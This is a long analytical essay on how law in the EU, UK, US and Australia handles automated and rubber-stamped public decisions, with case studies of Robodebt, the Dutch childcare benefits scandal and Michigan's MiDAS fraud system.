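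The other two concern unequal effects. A process may involve plenty of human input overall but none in some people's cases. With Universal Credit advances, for example, officials read the flagged requests, but most of the others go unread. Similarly, a fraud score may have no effect on most claimants but stop payments to a few. Lawyers can then dispute whether the score's significance depends on what it could do to anyone or only on what it did to the person complaining.

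Binns and Veale expected courts and regulators to struggle to find clear, fair and consistent answers. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts that the court in the SyRI case accepted that a fraud risk report significantly affected people, but did not say whether it met the definition of an automated decision. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing their article for Jotwell, thinks the focus on the final decision may be the most serious of the five problems, because earlier automation shapes the choices the official gets to make.

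### When the score is the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained only the broad method, and argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

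The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant might not get an explanation, because the bank would be the only decision-maker and couldn't explain the score, while SCHUFA could explain it but would have no duty to. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

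The ruling makes it much harder to escape Article 22 by describing a tool's output as advice. But the Court didn't say how much reliance counts as "strong". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time, and few agencies' reliance will be that easy to prove. Where officials agree with a tool only most of the time, having the same cases decided again without sight of its output could help show whether they are deferring to it, but a claimant can't make an agency do this.

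An agency could also argue that the ruling covers only scores that one organisation supplies to another. It would say that a benefits office that computes its own score both holds the explanation and makes the decision, so the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise. This argument looks weak, since an office can evade Article 22 as easily with its own score as with a bought one.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what people can ask for once Article 22 applies. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which personal data the company had used and how. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. A company that claims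 trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

Such an explanation could be very useful to a benefits claimant. If she learns that the result would have been different with £300 less in her account, she knows to send proof that the £300 belonged to her sister.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions to Article 22: explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. The third gives governments an option that companies mostly lack, because a parliament can permit the automated decisions its own agencies want to make, provided it adds safeguards. Germany's administrative procedure law allows fully automated decisions only where legislation permits them and the official would have had no discretion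 or margin of judgement. This limit is sensible, but a decision that needs no discretion can still rest on a wrong fact.

### Uber's reviewers

The clearest European ruling on token human review comes from a dispute between Uber and some drivers whose accounts it had closed for suspected fraud. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that staff in a specialist team had reviewed the cases, so the decisions weren't solely automated.

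The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications the reviewers had or that anyone had spoken to the drivers. The think tank FPF (2022) had already noted in a survey of European cases that "solely automated processing" can sometimes include human involvement. The court applied that idea to a company that could name its human reviewers and describe their procedure.

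The court also resolved the lack of evidence in the drivers' favour. Unlike the drivers, Uber could see how its review team worked, and it lost because it hadn't substantiated its account.

A much larger case followed in 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

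This fine is weaker evidence about nominal review than its size suggests. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations counted as automated because there was a "complete absence of human intervention". An agency whose officials click "confirm" can say that its process is different, but it would still have to deal with the 2023 ruling. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that the company says people are now involved.

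### The AI Act and a disputed amendment

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, whether or not a decision is solely automated. These include many systems used for public benefits, migration and courts. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

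Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An official's signature doesn't remove this right, because the output need not be the only basis for the decision. One of the Act's exceptions covers some software that only does preparatory work, but it doesn't cover software in the listed areas that profiles individuals. The fraud score in a benefits office would usually count as profiling.

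Laux and Ruschemeier argue that after SCHUFA, an agency could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. A trained official may have full authority to reject a score but always follow it in practice. The AI Act's requirements are mostly about whether the official could have intervened, whereas the test in SCHUFA is how much the score determined the result.

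Claimants will have to wait for most of this. The EU has postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, those not built into a regulated product such as a medical device, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it relies on the postponed rules for deciding what is high-risk, so anyone who invokes it now will probably face an argument about whether it applies yet. Under the Act as passed in 2024, older systems intended for public authorities could have until August 2030 to comply.

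In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions with a list of circumstances that permit them. It would also let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Commission presents this as clarification, but critics say it would turn a prohibition into a permission. The amendment remains contested and isn't law, so the original wording still applies.

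The contract clause would affect public agencies less than companies, since agencies mostly rely on legislation. The proposal also leaves "solely" undefined. If it passed unchanged, an agency could still argue that a human signature takes its decisions outside Article 22, and a court would need SCHUFA and the Uber ruling to answer that argument.

### The UK's definition

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and aren't retroactive, so the old article still governs earlier decisions. The ICO describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance and Sets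 Expectations*.

Article 22A deals with a signature added to an automated decision more directly than the EU text does. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so it matters for disability benefits. Under Article 22C, people must receive information about a solely automated decision and be able to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

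Ministers could undo much of this under Article 22D, which lets them make regulations specifying cases in which human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. A government could use these regulations to rule out token approval, or to declare that a particular department's approval process is good enough. Parliament has to approve them, but the government proposing them would often also run the department.

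The rules cover favourable decisions too. When DWP's software approves an advance and nobody reads the request, the applicant becomes legally entitled to money, so the approval appears to fall within Article 22A. The parallel rule for law enforcement, in the part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same test of human involvement but applies only if the legal effect is adverse.

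The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is the regulator's draft explanation of the new test. A human should review every decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome. The reviewer should be able to influence the result, have authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked cases have had no human involvement.

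Under the draft, the review has to come before the agency applies the decision, so a later appeal can't turn an automated refusal into a human one. Designing the software or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement. If the Polish job centres had been in the UK, the caseworkers who entered sixteen answers into the profiling system would also have needed to do something with the result for their involvement to count.

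But unlike the ICO's toolkit on human review, the criteria don't mention time. A claimant could argue that an official who gets two minutes per file can't have taken the data into account, but it would have been simpler for the criteria to require that officials have enough time.

The draft also leaves a gap for systems that apply simple rules. In the ICO's view, a system that applies a simple rule set by a human isn't making a decision of its own. Its example is a shop's software rejecting a type of payment card that the shop doesn't accept. A benefits office could say the same about software that stops payment whenever savings exceed the legal limit. The ICO treats refusing a benefit as a significant decision, but its example of an automated benefits decision involves profiling, so it doesn't settle whether software applying a fixed rule would count as making the decision. According to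 Hildebrandt, Binns and Veale's work raised a similar concern. Hildebrandt warns about laws that cover data-driven systems but omit those that follow fixed rules.

These criteria are still in draft. The ICO published them on 31 March 2026 and has closed the consultation. It said in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it would withdraw the previous guidance only once the new version was finished, and that the new version would inform a statutory code of practice. By July it was planning to publish the final text in "Winter 2026", and on 13 November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming.

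The American privacy group EPIC (2026) objects that the draft leaves a loophole for a human who presses a button while the software makes all the decisions. But that person's involvement isn't meaningful under the draft's own criteria, so the safeguards should apply. The more serious problem is that the agency itself decides whether its human involvement is meaningful. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* found that most of the employers examined thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, when the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. Those employers would have had no reason to offer applicants the safeguards, and applicants would have been unlikely to suspect that they were missing.

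### The duty to find out whether the software works

Even a perfect test of meaningful involvement leaves out people whose reviewer did the job properly but relied on a bad tool. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that English common law can help them. (Aziz Huq, who argues for a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, is a different author.) Article 22C doesn't cover augmented decisions, but public authorities also have a duty to inquire, which comes from a 1970s case about schools in Tameside.

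A newly elected council had dropped its predecessor's plan to turn grammar schools into comprehensives. It therefore had to select pupils for the grammar schools quickly, while teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan. He knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't established whether the council could select pupils reasonably without them. Lord Diplock considered that the Secretary of State hadn't taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed.

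Huq would apply this to software. If a tool's recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should ask whether the tool is suitable and reliable, as well as whether the facts of the case are right. The more an official relies on the tool, the more the authority needs to know about it. A claimant could then challenge the decision without proving that the official merely rubber-stamped the recommendation.

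But the standard is hard to meet. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about where to rebury Richard III, the court explained that a public authority chooses what inquiries to make, and that judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought those inquiries adequate. Showing that further checks would have been sensible isn't enough. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig suggests that AI may call for closer review by the courts. Huq thinks the existing standard can still work, because what an authority rationally needs to know changes when it relies heavily on software.

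DWP would probably pass this test for its advances model, since it has published a fairness assessment and samples low-risk requests. The Home Office's asylum summaries are a closer case because many failed the department's own checks, so it can't easily say it has no reason to look further. It could reply that officials must read all the evidence anyway, but a court would then want to know whether they do.

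The duty also leaves a gap, because an authority might commission an excellent study of its software and then let officials sign whatever comes out. The study could satisfy *Tameside*, so the claimant would need another argument, such as that officials had unlawfully given up their discretion by treating the score as a rule. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) treats the partly automated process, with an "official in the loop", as the setting where automation bias matters most. How far judges can police this bias is unsettled. In a lecture published as Sales (2025), Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, discussed how judicial review is and isn't yet suited to AI decisions. A claimant could also argue for Huq's extension of the duty, but he cites no ruling that has adopted it.

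### Discretion, a letter and an immune judge

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court mainly considered whether the judge had been free to ignore a risk score. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent, and a judge who had seen his high COMPAS scores sentenced him to six years in prison. The developer wouldn't disclose how the software weighed its inputs, so Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge its accuracy.

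The court replied that he could check his own answers and the public records the software had used. It barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required a written warning about the tool's limits, including its secret method and doubts about how it classified minority defendants. But it didn't require anyone to check whether judges who read the warning relied on the score less. Under SCHUFA, the court would have had to ask how strongly the judge drew on the score, even if the judge was free in theory to ignore it.

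Australia's 2018 *Pintarich* ruling went against the taxpayer. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax officer keyed some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter saying that he could settle the debt by paying about A$839,000, including the interest. He paid, but the tax office later said that it had sent the letter by mistake and that he still owed interest.

The Full Federal Court sided with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Nobody at the tax office had concluded that Pintarich could stop paying interest, so the letter was not a decision. In his dissent, Justice Kerr argued that the legal idea of a decision has to change as technology changes how governments make decisions. His view is also fairer to people who receive official letters, since they can't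 know what the sender was thinking.

The majority's reasoning can help or hurt someone who receives an unfavourable automated letter. They might use it to argue that no valid decision exists, but they might also find that there is nothing for a court to review, because some Australian rights to judicial review require a "decision". Several Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's. Under those statutes, the claimant has a decision to challenge but can't object merely because no human made it.

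The American case *Phillips v. Parlade* concerned something closer to pure rubber-stamping. T. Matthew Phillips sued a Nevada family court judge, Mari Parlade, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling. He argued that a ruling made without human thought wasn't a "judicial act", and that she therefore lost the immunity that protects judges from lawsuits. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026) sets out his argument.

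On 12 August 2026 federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case. She looked at the kind of act rather than how Parlade had performed it. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute concerned a case before Parlade, and nobody alleged that the events had happened outside her chambers. Navarro therefore didn't have to decide whether Parlade had used AI, and the allegation remains unproven.

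It was a poor test case. Yona's *No Can Sue* reports that Phillips is a lawyer but represented himself. He also offered no authority for one of his main arguments. A magistrate judge had already asked, in the US District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause*, why the court shouldn't declare him a vexatious litigant. Another federal court could decide differently, but judicial immunity in the US covers even malicious acts, so a better-argued case would probably fail too.

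Phillips leaves other routes open. Eugene Volokh, writing in Reason, lists an appeal to a higher state court, a petition for mandamus (an order telling a judge to carry out a legal duty) or a similar remedy, and a complaint to the state's judicial disciplinary body. An appeal is the most promising because it can change the result. But appeal judges normally examine the ruling and the record, so if AI produced a legally sound order, they may see no reason to ask who wrote it. The disciplinary body can examine the judge's conduct, but it generally leaves the ruling in place.

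In *Butz v. Economou* (1978), the US Supreme Court extended judges' immunity from damages suits to federal agency officials who decide cases much as judges do. An official who signed a machine-written decision after a benefits hearing could therefore rely on similar reasoning if the claimant sued.

### What a claimant must prove

The claimant's task varies a great deal between these rules, but the other side nearly always has the evidence.

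| Rule or ruling | What the claimant needs to establish | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | No human really decided, or the decision drew strongly on a score | The agency, and the supplier of any bought score |
| AI Act Article 86 | A high-risk system's output was a basis for a harmful decision | The agency |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | There was no meaningful human involvement | The agency |
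| *Tameside* | No reasonable authority would have thought its inquiries adequate | The agency and its supplier |
| *Loomis* | The score, rather than other factors, determined the sentence | The judge, with the formula held by the developer |
| *Pintarich* | A person reached the conclusion stated in the letter | The agency |
| Appeal after *Phillips* | The ruling is legally wrong, since AI use alone may not be enough | The court record, with details of AI use held by the judge and staff |

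Laux and Ruschemeier consider it "almost impossible" to prove from outside that a human made a decision. It is about as hard for an outsider to prove that no human did.

The GDPR's right to information guarantees the explanation described in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling only for decisions covered by Article 22. A claimant may therefore need evidence that a decision was automated before they can get the explanation that would help show it. They can still request the personal data the agency holds, including a score, and the GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply. National procedure partly determines whether a judge turns that general responsibility into a practical burden of proof. The Amsterdam appeal judges came close to doing so when they held Uber's thin account of its reviewers against the company.

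UK law is circular in a similar way. An agency must tell people about a solely automated decision, but it won't send that notice if it believes its human review is meaningful. In judicial review, public authorities have a duty of candour, so they must give the court a full and accurate account of how they decided. But the claimant normally has to start the case promptly and within three months, and may not learn in that time that software was involved.

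The best remedy for the lack of evidence is a record made when the official decides. The ICO's draft says that organisations should keep a record showing how the human was involved, but it doesn't specify the contents, so a note that "a caseworker reviewed this case" could count. A useful record would include the computer logs and the official's reasons, even for agreeing with the software. Once the AI Act's postponed duties apply, Article 26 will require users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An appeal can easily take longer, so an agency that keeps logs only for the minimum period may lawfully delete ones the claimant still needs.

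## Why wrong decisions stood for years in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan

A claimant who gets the evidence and wins may still change only their own case. In Australia, tribunal members repeatedly ruled that a method of calculating welfare debts did not prove that a debt existed. The department corrected the cases it had lost but kept using the method. In the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan, too, officials had good reason to know that many decisions were wrong, years before most of the people affected got any money back.

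### Australia: Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran a scheme popularly known as "Robodebt" from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, reported on it in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the report's overview.

Entitlement to benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. DHS took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often as one sum for a whole year, and divided it equally among the fortnights. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then lose her job, claim benefit for the other 13 and truthfully report no earnings. Her employer would report A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. If benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar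 earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software would calculate that DHS had overpaid her by A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$2,275 in total. A 10% penalty would bring the demand to A$2,502.50, although she owed nothing.

Her case isn't unusual. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the Commission, found that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings and that many people received benefits for only part of a year, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

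DHS had compared its records with tax data for years, but officials used to investigate the differences by picking about 20,000 files a year, checking each one, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, mostly online. The recipient now had to disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips five years old, though the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. DHS deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

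In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The same year, DHS found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual calculations, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. Some of those differences may have been small, but DHS knew that the method nearly always gave a wrong figure.

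A minute to ministers in February 2015 still said the plan needed new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet a month later didn't mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a DHS manager had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officials while they were preparing that proposal.

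By January 2017 newspapers were widely reporting false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, had opened an inquiry. DSS gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely told him that DHS had since changed the plan. He decided not to question the scheme's legality in his report, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior DSS official had intentionally misled him and that this was serious corrupt conduct. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, and it referred nobody to prosecutors because key admissions weren't admissible in a criminal trial.

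DHS also put a human back into the process in 2017 by requiring a manual step before the system calculated a debt from averages. This didn't help the student, because an official could do the assigned task correctly, checking that A$13,000 divided by 26 is A$500, and still approve the debt.

### The rulings that DHS neither appealed nor followed

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several members, including the law professor Terry Carney in 2017, set debts aside because average earnings alone can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The law required the head of DSS to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and a department could appeal decisions it disagreed with to the tribunal's higher tier.

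DHS disagreed with the tribunal's decisions but didn't appeal. It obtained other evidence for each person who won, as the tribunal directed, and kept averaging everybody else's income. The tribunal didn't publish first-tier decisions, so later claimants couldn't find them. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, explains that an appeal would have made the cases public. The Royal Commission found that DSS had avoided bad publicity because the cases stayed out of public view.

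A manager of the appeals branch told the Commission that she hadn't read the key 2017 ruling and that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person per year, though the staff had other work. The branch only needed to find rulings that rejected a method rather than a single calculation.

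In August 2018 an outside law firm told DSS in a draft opinion that the method was not permissible. DSS never had the draft finalised and didn't act on it.

Two cases in the Federal Court forced a decision. In the first, brought by Madeleine Masterton, DHS used other evidence to recalculate her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. DHS also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September 2019 that averages alone couldn't establish a debt. The government then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared the same thing, five years after the first legal warning.

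The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion. A class action settled in November 2020 added about A$112 million in compensation, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. That is under A$300 for each person who got a refund. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the class members hadn't had when they settled, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. In September 2026, Parliament passed a bill on how other laws treat those payments, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records.

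Money couldn't repair all of it. The Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after DHS raised alleged debts against them.

### The Netherlands: childcare benefits

Dutch parents can get much of the cost of childcare back as an allowance. The benefits office of the tax administration pays it in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the office used a machine learning model to score new applications for risk. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. The applications with the highest scores went to officials. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator, and that this was discriminatory.

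Formally, the model only selected files, which an official then examined. But Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official got no information about why an application had scored highly. A reviewer in that position would look for something wrong, and would usually find it in a year's worth of childcare paperwork.

Many families got into trouble because of decisions that officials made without the model. After a political outcry in 2013 over gangs that had claimed allowances in the names of Bulgarians, the office set up a team to pursue childcare agencies it suspected of fraud. In the best-known case, it stopped payments to about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven, without first establishing that the individual parents had done anything wrong. In another investigation, officials asked for a list of all applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

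The recovery rule ruined families. Parents who couldn't prove that they had paid the full cost of the childcare, including their own share, lost the allowance for the whole year. Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the allowance covers €8,000 of it, and the parent can prove that she paid only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. A proportional rule would let her keep 80% of the €9,500 she can account for, so she would repay €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €8,000. The office also refused ordinary payment plans to parents it had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence, and it sometimes applied the label with very little investigation.

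Parents who went to court faced the same rule. Under the statute, a parent owed the full amount to be recovered. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, interpreted this as leaving no room for leniency, and lower courts largely followed it. For years, a judge could therefore look closely at a parent's case and still uphold a wildly disproportionate debt.

Some warnings were specific. In March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the office had been wrong to stop a payment in the Eindhoven case. An in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, then advised in a memo that the office had acted culpably and should compensate the parents. Her managers set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman called for apologies and compensation for 232 of the families. The office kept fighting many of the parents. When some of them finally received their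 files in 2019, officials had blacked out page after page.

Eva González Pérez (a lawyer for the parents), members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL kept pursuing the matter until the Council of State reversed itself in October 2019. Although the statute hadn't changed, the Council now held that the office could set the allowance in proportion to what parents had paid, and could limit what it recovered. In a 2021 review of its own conduct, the Council admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

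A Dutch parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in December 2020. The government resigned the following month. It had promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, and it later cancelled many of their debts. Roughly 70,000 people applied for help, and the authorities recognised about 40,000 as victims. Working out what each had lost took years.

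The model and the rule did different kinds of harm. The model affected which files officials opened, and it exposed people without Dutch citizenship to more checks. The rule turned a missing €500 into a debt of €8,000. Parents with incomplete receipts would still have faced ruin if the office had chosen files at random, though the burden would have been more evenly spread. If the office had kept the model but reclaimed money in proportion to what was missing, the selection would still have been discriminatory, but the typical bill would have been a few hundred euros.

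### Michigan: MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went furthest in removing officials from decisions. GovTech reports that its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decided fraud cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, including cases on claims dating back to 2007.

MiDAS compared what claimants reported with what employers reported. One claimant, whose part-time job paid her every two weeks, reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. Because the figures didn't match, the software classified her claim as fraudulent. She needed a year and a half to clear her name and learned the details of the claim against her only at the end, according to Northern Express (2025).

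Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch isn't evidence of intent. The system sent people a questionnaire to establish it, often to an online account they had stopped using when they found work. Someone who didn't answer within ten days could be found guilty by default. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, so a $1,000 mismatch became a $5,000 debt, which the agency could take from wages and tax refunds.

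Michigan's auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, and that in 2014 the state's unemployment agency hadn't given people proper notice, which kept them from appealing in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). By the summer of 2015, claimants' lawyers were complaining publicly (Michigan Public, *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*, 2015). That August, with a federal lawsuit pending, the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone.

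The agency then reviewed its old cases, starting with 22,427 decisions that the computer had made by itself. It found no fraud in 20,965 of them, a 93% error rate, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). People had been winning appeals at almost exactly the same rate, so the agency could have relied on its own appeal figures here, even though people who appeal are often unrepresentative of those who don't.

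Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency then began reviewing roughly 28,000 cases that the computer had identified and staff had had some part in. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Both this rate and the rate for machine-only cases had fallen somewhat by the end of the review, which found that 85% of 40,195 machine-only findings and 44% of 22,589 findings with some staff involvement were wrong.

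Nearly half of the accusations were wrong even with an official involved. Because nobody assigned the cases at random, the figures cannot show whether officials halved the error rate. The cases that reached staff may have been different to begin with, and "some involvement" could mean a phone call to the claimant or a click. In 72% of the reversals among cases involving an official, the agency had averaged quarterly wages across weeks, an error that a weekly payslip would have exposed. Robodebt made the same mistake with fortnights. A reversal means that the agency no longer found fraud, though some of these people may still have been overpaid by accident.

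The Associated Press (2017) reported that the head of Michigan's unemployment agency was moved to other work in January 2017. In August the state said it was refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

A refund doesn't compensate someone for a car or home lost in the meantime. Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued for damages in 2015, arguing that the agency had taken their property without due process. The state replied that they had missed a six-month deadline for giving notice of a claim. In 2017 an appeals court agreed, counting the six months from the agency's letters accusing them of fraud. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed in 2019 and counted from the day the agency took the money. By that count Bauserman had met the deadline, but not every plaintiff had.

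The state then argued that people couldn't claim damages from it for breaching the state constitution. In 2022 the same court rejected this by four votes to three. If one more judge had sided with the state, the people in the case might have received only their refunds. The parties settled for $20 million. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the people in the case had by then waited nearly nine years and would get back more than the agency had falsely claimed from them.

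### Who knew, and who could stop it

In each place, people close to the decisions knew about the problems early on but could not shut the systems down. DSS had its lawyers' advice before Robodebt began, and Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, raised her concerns with supervisors in early 2016 and with the head of the department a year later. The Dutch benefits office had Palmen's memo, and Michigan had lost a long run of appeals.

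The people who could have stopped these systems had reasons to keep them running. The Australian government expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Dutch politicians had demanded a hard line on fraud, and Michigan's penalties brought the agency a windfall. Stopping would also have meant admitting that earlier decisions were wrong, which became harder with every month of new debts.

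The Australian and Dutch failures weaken the argument for moving the main check to an outside institution. Australia's ombudsman had a legal brief and was already investigating, but two departments led him to the wrong answer by controlling which documents he saw. The Dutch courts were independent and powerful, yet they enforced the harshest part of the system. An outside body can do better than a reviewer with two minutes per case, but only if it can get the file and is willing to question the rule.

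In Australia and Michigan, a successful appeal helped only the person who brought it. An Australian tribunal ruling cancelled one person's debt but was not published. Michigan claimants who won an appeal cleared their own names, but the state kept using the software to accuse others on the same grounds. In the Netherlands, the lower courts followed the Council of State's interpretation of the law, so it affected every parent. This made things worse for most of the period because the interpretation was wrong. After the Council changed it, parents whose cases had closed still needed the government to reopen them.

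### Where blaming the algorithm misleads

Robodebt's software divided income by the number of fortnights because officials had told it to. It didn't learn or predict anything. The best evidence that the computer wasn't the root of the problem is that staff worked through cases by hand under the same policy from July 2015, before DHS introduced the online system. According to the Attorney-General's Department, this manual programme had already greatly increased the use of averaging.

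Automation let DHS do harm on a scale and at a speed that no office could have matched by hiring more people. Officials had once reviewed about 20,000 files a year, but in September 2016 DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week. A caseworker who phoned the student would probably have heard about the job she lost.

Blaming the algorithm leads to the wrong repair. A more accurate model wouldn't have lowered a Dutch parent's €8,000 debt, and a reviewer told to apply averages would have approved the student's debt. It is also convenient for managers because, like blaming the nearest human in a "moral crumple zone", it leaves out the people who chose the rule.

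### Australia's unfinished reform

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and published business rules. It also recommended a body with power to audit such systems. The Australian Government accepted 56 of the 57 recommendations, in full or in principle.

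The framework still doesn't exist. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it again announced that the Attorney-General would lead the work (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). On 7 September an independent MP, Kate Chaney, introduced her own bill. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards, according to *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (Kate Chaney MP, 2026).

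Chaney's bill would generally ban agencies from automating discretionary judgements. Agencies would have to assess the risks first, explain automated decisions to the people affected and ensure a human can override high-risk systems, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill would also create a public register and let the Ombudsman audit systems.

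Of these safeguards, the override would probably have helped least against Robodebt, since DHS had staff in the process and still used income averaging. The officials who kept averaging out of the Cabinet paper might have left it out of a risk assessment too. Audits would have been more useful if the auditor could have taken the documents instead of asking for them. Publishing the rule would have helped people understand their debts, but newspapers had explained averaging by January 2017 and the scheme ran for nearly three more years.

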